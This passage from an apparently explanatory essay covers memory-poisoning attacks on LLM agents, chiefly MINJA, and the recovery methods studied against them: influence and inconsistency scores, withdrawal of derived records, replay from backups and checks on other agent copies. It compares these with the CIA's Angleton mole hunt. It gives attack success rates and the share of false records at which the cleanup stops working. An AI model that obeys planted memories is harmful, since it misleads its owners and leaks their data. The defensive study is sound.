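Tan and colleagues tested this on MINJA, the attack used in the hospital experiment. In one test, the false records made an agent give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that mentioned food. In the other, an agent was shopping for a toothbrush in a simulated online shop, and the false records steered it towards the attacker's chosen product. The table shows how often the attack succeeded before and after the clean-up.

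| Test and model | Before | Influence score only | Inconsistency score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

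Deleting the same number of records at random made almost no difference. The 10% figure for DeepSeek is uncertain because Tan and colleagues report 0% for the same conditions elsewhere in the paper.

The method stops working quite suddenly as the share of false records in the memory grows. In the question test, it worked when 20% of the records were false, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 40–70% of the time. In the shopping test, it stopped working somewhere between 15% and 24%. With that many false records, removing one changes little, and they don't look inconsistent because they agree with each other. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring the whole memory to an earlier state in such cases.

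MemAudit can't help with harm that nobody has noticed, and it works best if the agent's logs show which memories it retrieved. Tan and colleagues tried only one attack and measured success only on the tasks it targeted, so the results don't show whether the deletions made the agent worse at other tasks. For the building firm, the influence score would probably be enough once an employee had noticed the leak. The inconsistency score would add little, because the entry doesn't contradict anything else in the notes.

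### Why deleting one record may not be enough

Removing a false record from an agent's memory can leave the same claim in other records that the agent derived from it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or replaced source records in six memory systems. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records remained available to the agent, and more than 92% of its later actions still used outdated information.

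The researchers' own system first withdraws everything derived from the bad source, then rebuilds what it can from sound records. Withdrawal cut the share of derived material still available to 0%, though only because the researchers gave the system a complete record of what came from what. Rebuilding was much less successful. After a deletion, the system restored 22.4% of the records it tried to rebuild in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other, close to the most any method could restore under the same rules.

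How much of a conversation the agent summarises at once affects how many memories the owner loses when removing messages. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test on ten long conversations in which removing 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories derived from them when the agent had summarised whole sessions. The loss was 3.8% when it summarised four messages at a time.

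*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to lose less by keeping any later record that also has a trustworthy source. It removes the rest from use and repeats only the steps that affect the agent's final answer. In 150 test cases where the faulty memories were already known, it corrected the answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a language model that judged what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the error came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the language model's repairs.

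One reason may be that a record is kept if it has even one trustworthy source, including when that source supports only part of the contents. Suppose the building firm's agent had combined the stranger's entry with those of ten genuine customers in a new mailing list. The list would be kept because of the genuine entries, and the stranger would stay on it.

Mixed records like this are hard to clean automatically. *memorywire* (2026) describes a recovery test with 30 planted entries, some of which hid an instruction inside a genuine memory from a trusted source. No automatic method removed those without also destroying the genuine memory, so the system sets them aside for a person to review.

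The false claim may also have reached other agents. If the building firm's agent had shared its contact list with an agent that sends invoices, removing the claim from the first agent would not remove it from the second. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Only 27 of them offer any way to return to an earlier state, and almost all of that research concerns single agents.

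None of these methods can undo what has happened outside the agent. The building firm can correct the phone number and stop a payment that hasn't gone through, but the stranger will still know its prices. The firm may have to change them, or at least assume that a competitor knows them.

### Checking the other copies

An attack that works on one copy of an AI model will probably work on other copies in the same circumstances, so finding one manipulated copy is a reason to suspect the others. An agency that catches a recruited spy has little reason to suspect everyone who took the same training course.

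Suppose the stranger wrote to five copies of the building firm's agent, each with a 60% chance of storing the false contact, and one copy is found to have stored it. If the results were independent, the chance that the other four were clean would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. Since copies share weaknesses, finding one affected copy makes it even more likely that others are affected.

Copies of the agent may be vulnerable even if the manipulator never contacted them and they have stored nothing false. The owner should first check agents that received the same messages or share a memory, then test the remaining copies for the same weakness. Agents running on other models need checking too, because the MINJA attack worked on all three models that Tan and colleagues tried.

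### Replaying the lost weeks

If the building firm has a copy of its agent's memory from before the stranger's first email, it can restore that copy. This removes every false record the stranger caused, but also everything true that the agent learned in those five weeks.

The firm can recover much of the loss by disconnecting the restored agent's sending tools and giving it the same five weeks of mail without the stranger's messages. The CIA could never have rerun nine years of its work without Ames. Comparing the agent's new memory with the manipulated one would show roughly what the stranger had changed. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent may take different notes each time it reads the same mail, and any messages the stranger sent under another name would still be in the mail.

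Before reconnecting the restored agent, the firm still has to block the route the stranger used to reach it, for instance by having an employee approve each new contact.

### James Angleton's search for moles

An organisation can also harm itself by suspecting too much. James Angleton ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974. According to *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011), he became convinced that the KGB had senior spies in the agency and was using them to send it false sources.

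Angleton's suspicion was reasonable at first. Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, points out that the Soviets had a long record of infiltrating other services and that Western operations were visibly failing around 1960. But he relied on one KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, whose claims became steadily more fantastic, and Angleton had no other source to check them against.

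Some of the people harmed were CIA employees. The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016) says the agency arranged compensation for some of the people Angleton had falsely accused. It also cites journalist David Wise, who says Angleton ruined the careers of dozens of innocent people.

The CIA also passed up possible sources. According to an internal study from 1976, which the CIA released in 2019, the defector Yuri Nosenko suggested recruiting two Soviet diplomats he knew. The CIA had independent evidence that both might be willing, but officers in its Soviet division took this as a sign that the KGB was offering them as bait. The CIA did occasionally try to follow up. The study concludes that this way of thinking "shattered the whole basis for confirmation". If every source might belong to one deception, no source can be treated as independent, and agreement between two sources only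 makes them look more suspicious.

This was especially harmful because almost all the CIA's important Soviet-bloc sources before 1970 had volunteered. The study says nobody knows how many more the agency could have gained. Several senior officers told its investigators that the theory had set intelligence work back by years.

The study looked closely at only a few cases, and Robarge notes that opinion inside the CIA turned sharply against Angleton as soon as he left. But the agency's inspector general had already criticised the Soviet division in 1968, while Angleton still ran counterintelligence, for seeing Soviet intelligence at work everywhere. Robarge credits Angleton with helping to expose Soviet spies in several Western countries, but judges that he did more harm than good. He also thinks the hunt for spies inside the CIA did more damage than the one Soviet spy known to have been there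 in those years.

### When every alarm leads to a reset

Wiping an AI agent's memory after every alarm harms the people who rely on it, even though the agent has no career to ruin. If a daily test raised a false alarm every few weeks and the firm reset the agent each time, the agent would repeatedly lose what customers had told it.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) measures a milder version of this problem. Its method weakens suspicious memories, then gradually restores those that seem harmless. Without the restoration step, accuracy fell from 85% to 67% for an agent that answers questions about hospital records, and from 61% to 38% for another. One of the attacks on the second agent also went back to succeeding every time, so suppressing more memories didn't make it safer.

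Distrust can also affect outsiders. If the building firm blocked every supplier whose details had changed, it would turn away genuine business, much as the CIA turned away possible sources. And if it treated a supplier's confirmation by phone as further evidence of fraud, honest suppliers would have no way to prove that their new details were real.

Angleton never put his whole case in writing, so his colleagues couldn't test it. The building firm can avoid that mistake by writing down which record it suspects, what harm the record might have caused, and what evidence would clear it. Meanwhile, the firm can set the record aside and have an employee approve outgoing files. The agent can keep the rest of its memory and keep answering the mail. If the signed contract confirms the disputed details, the firm can restore the record.
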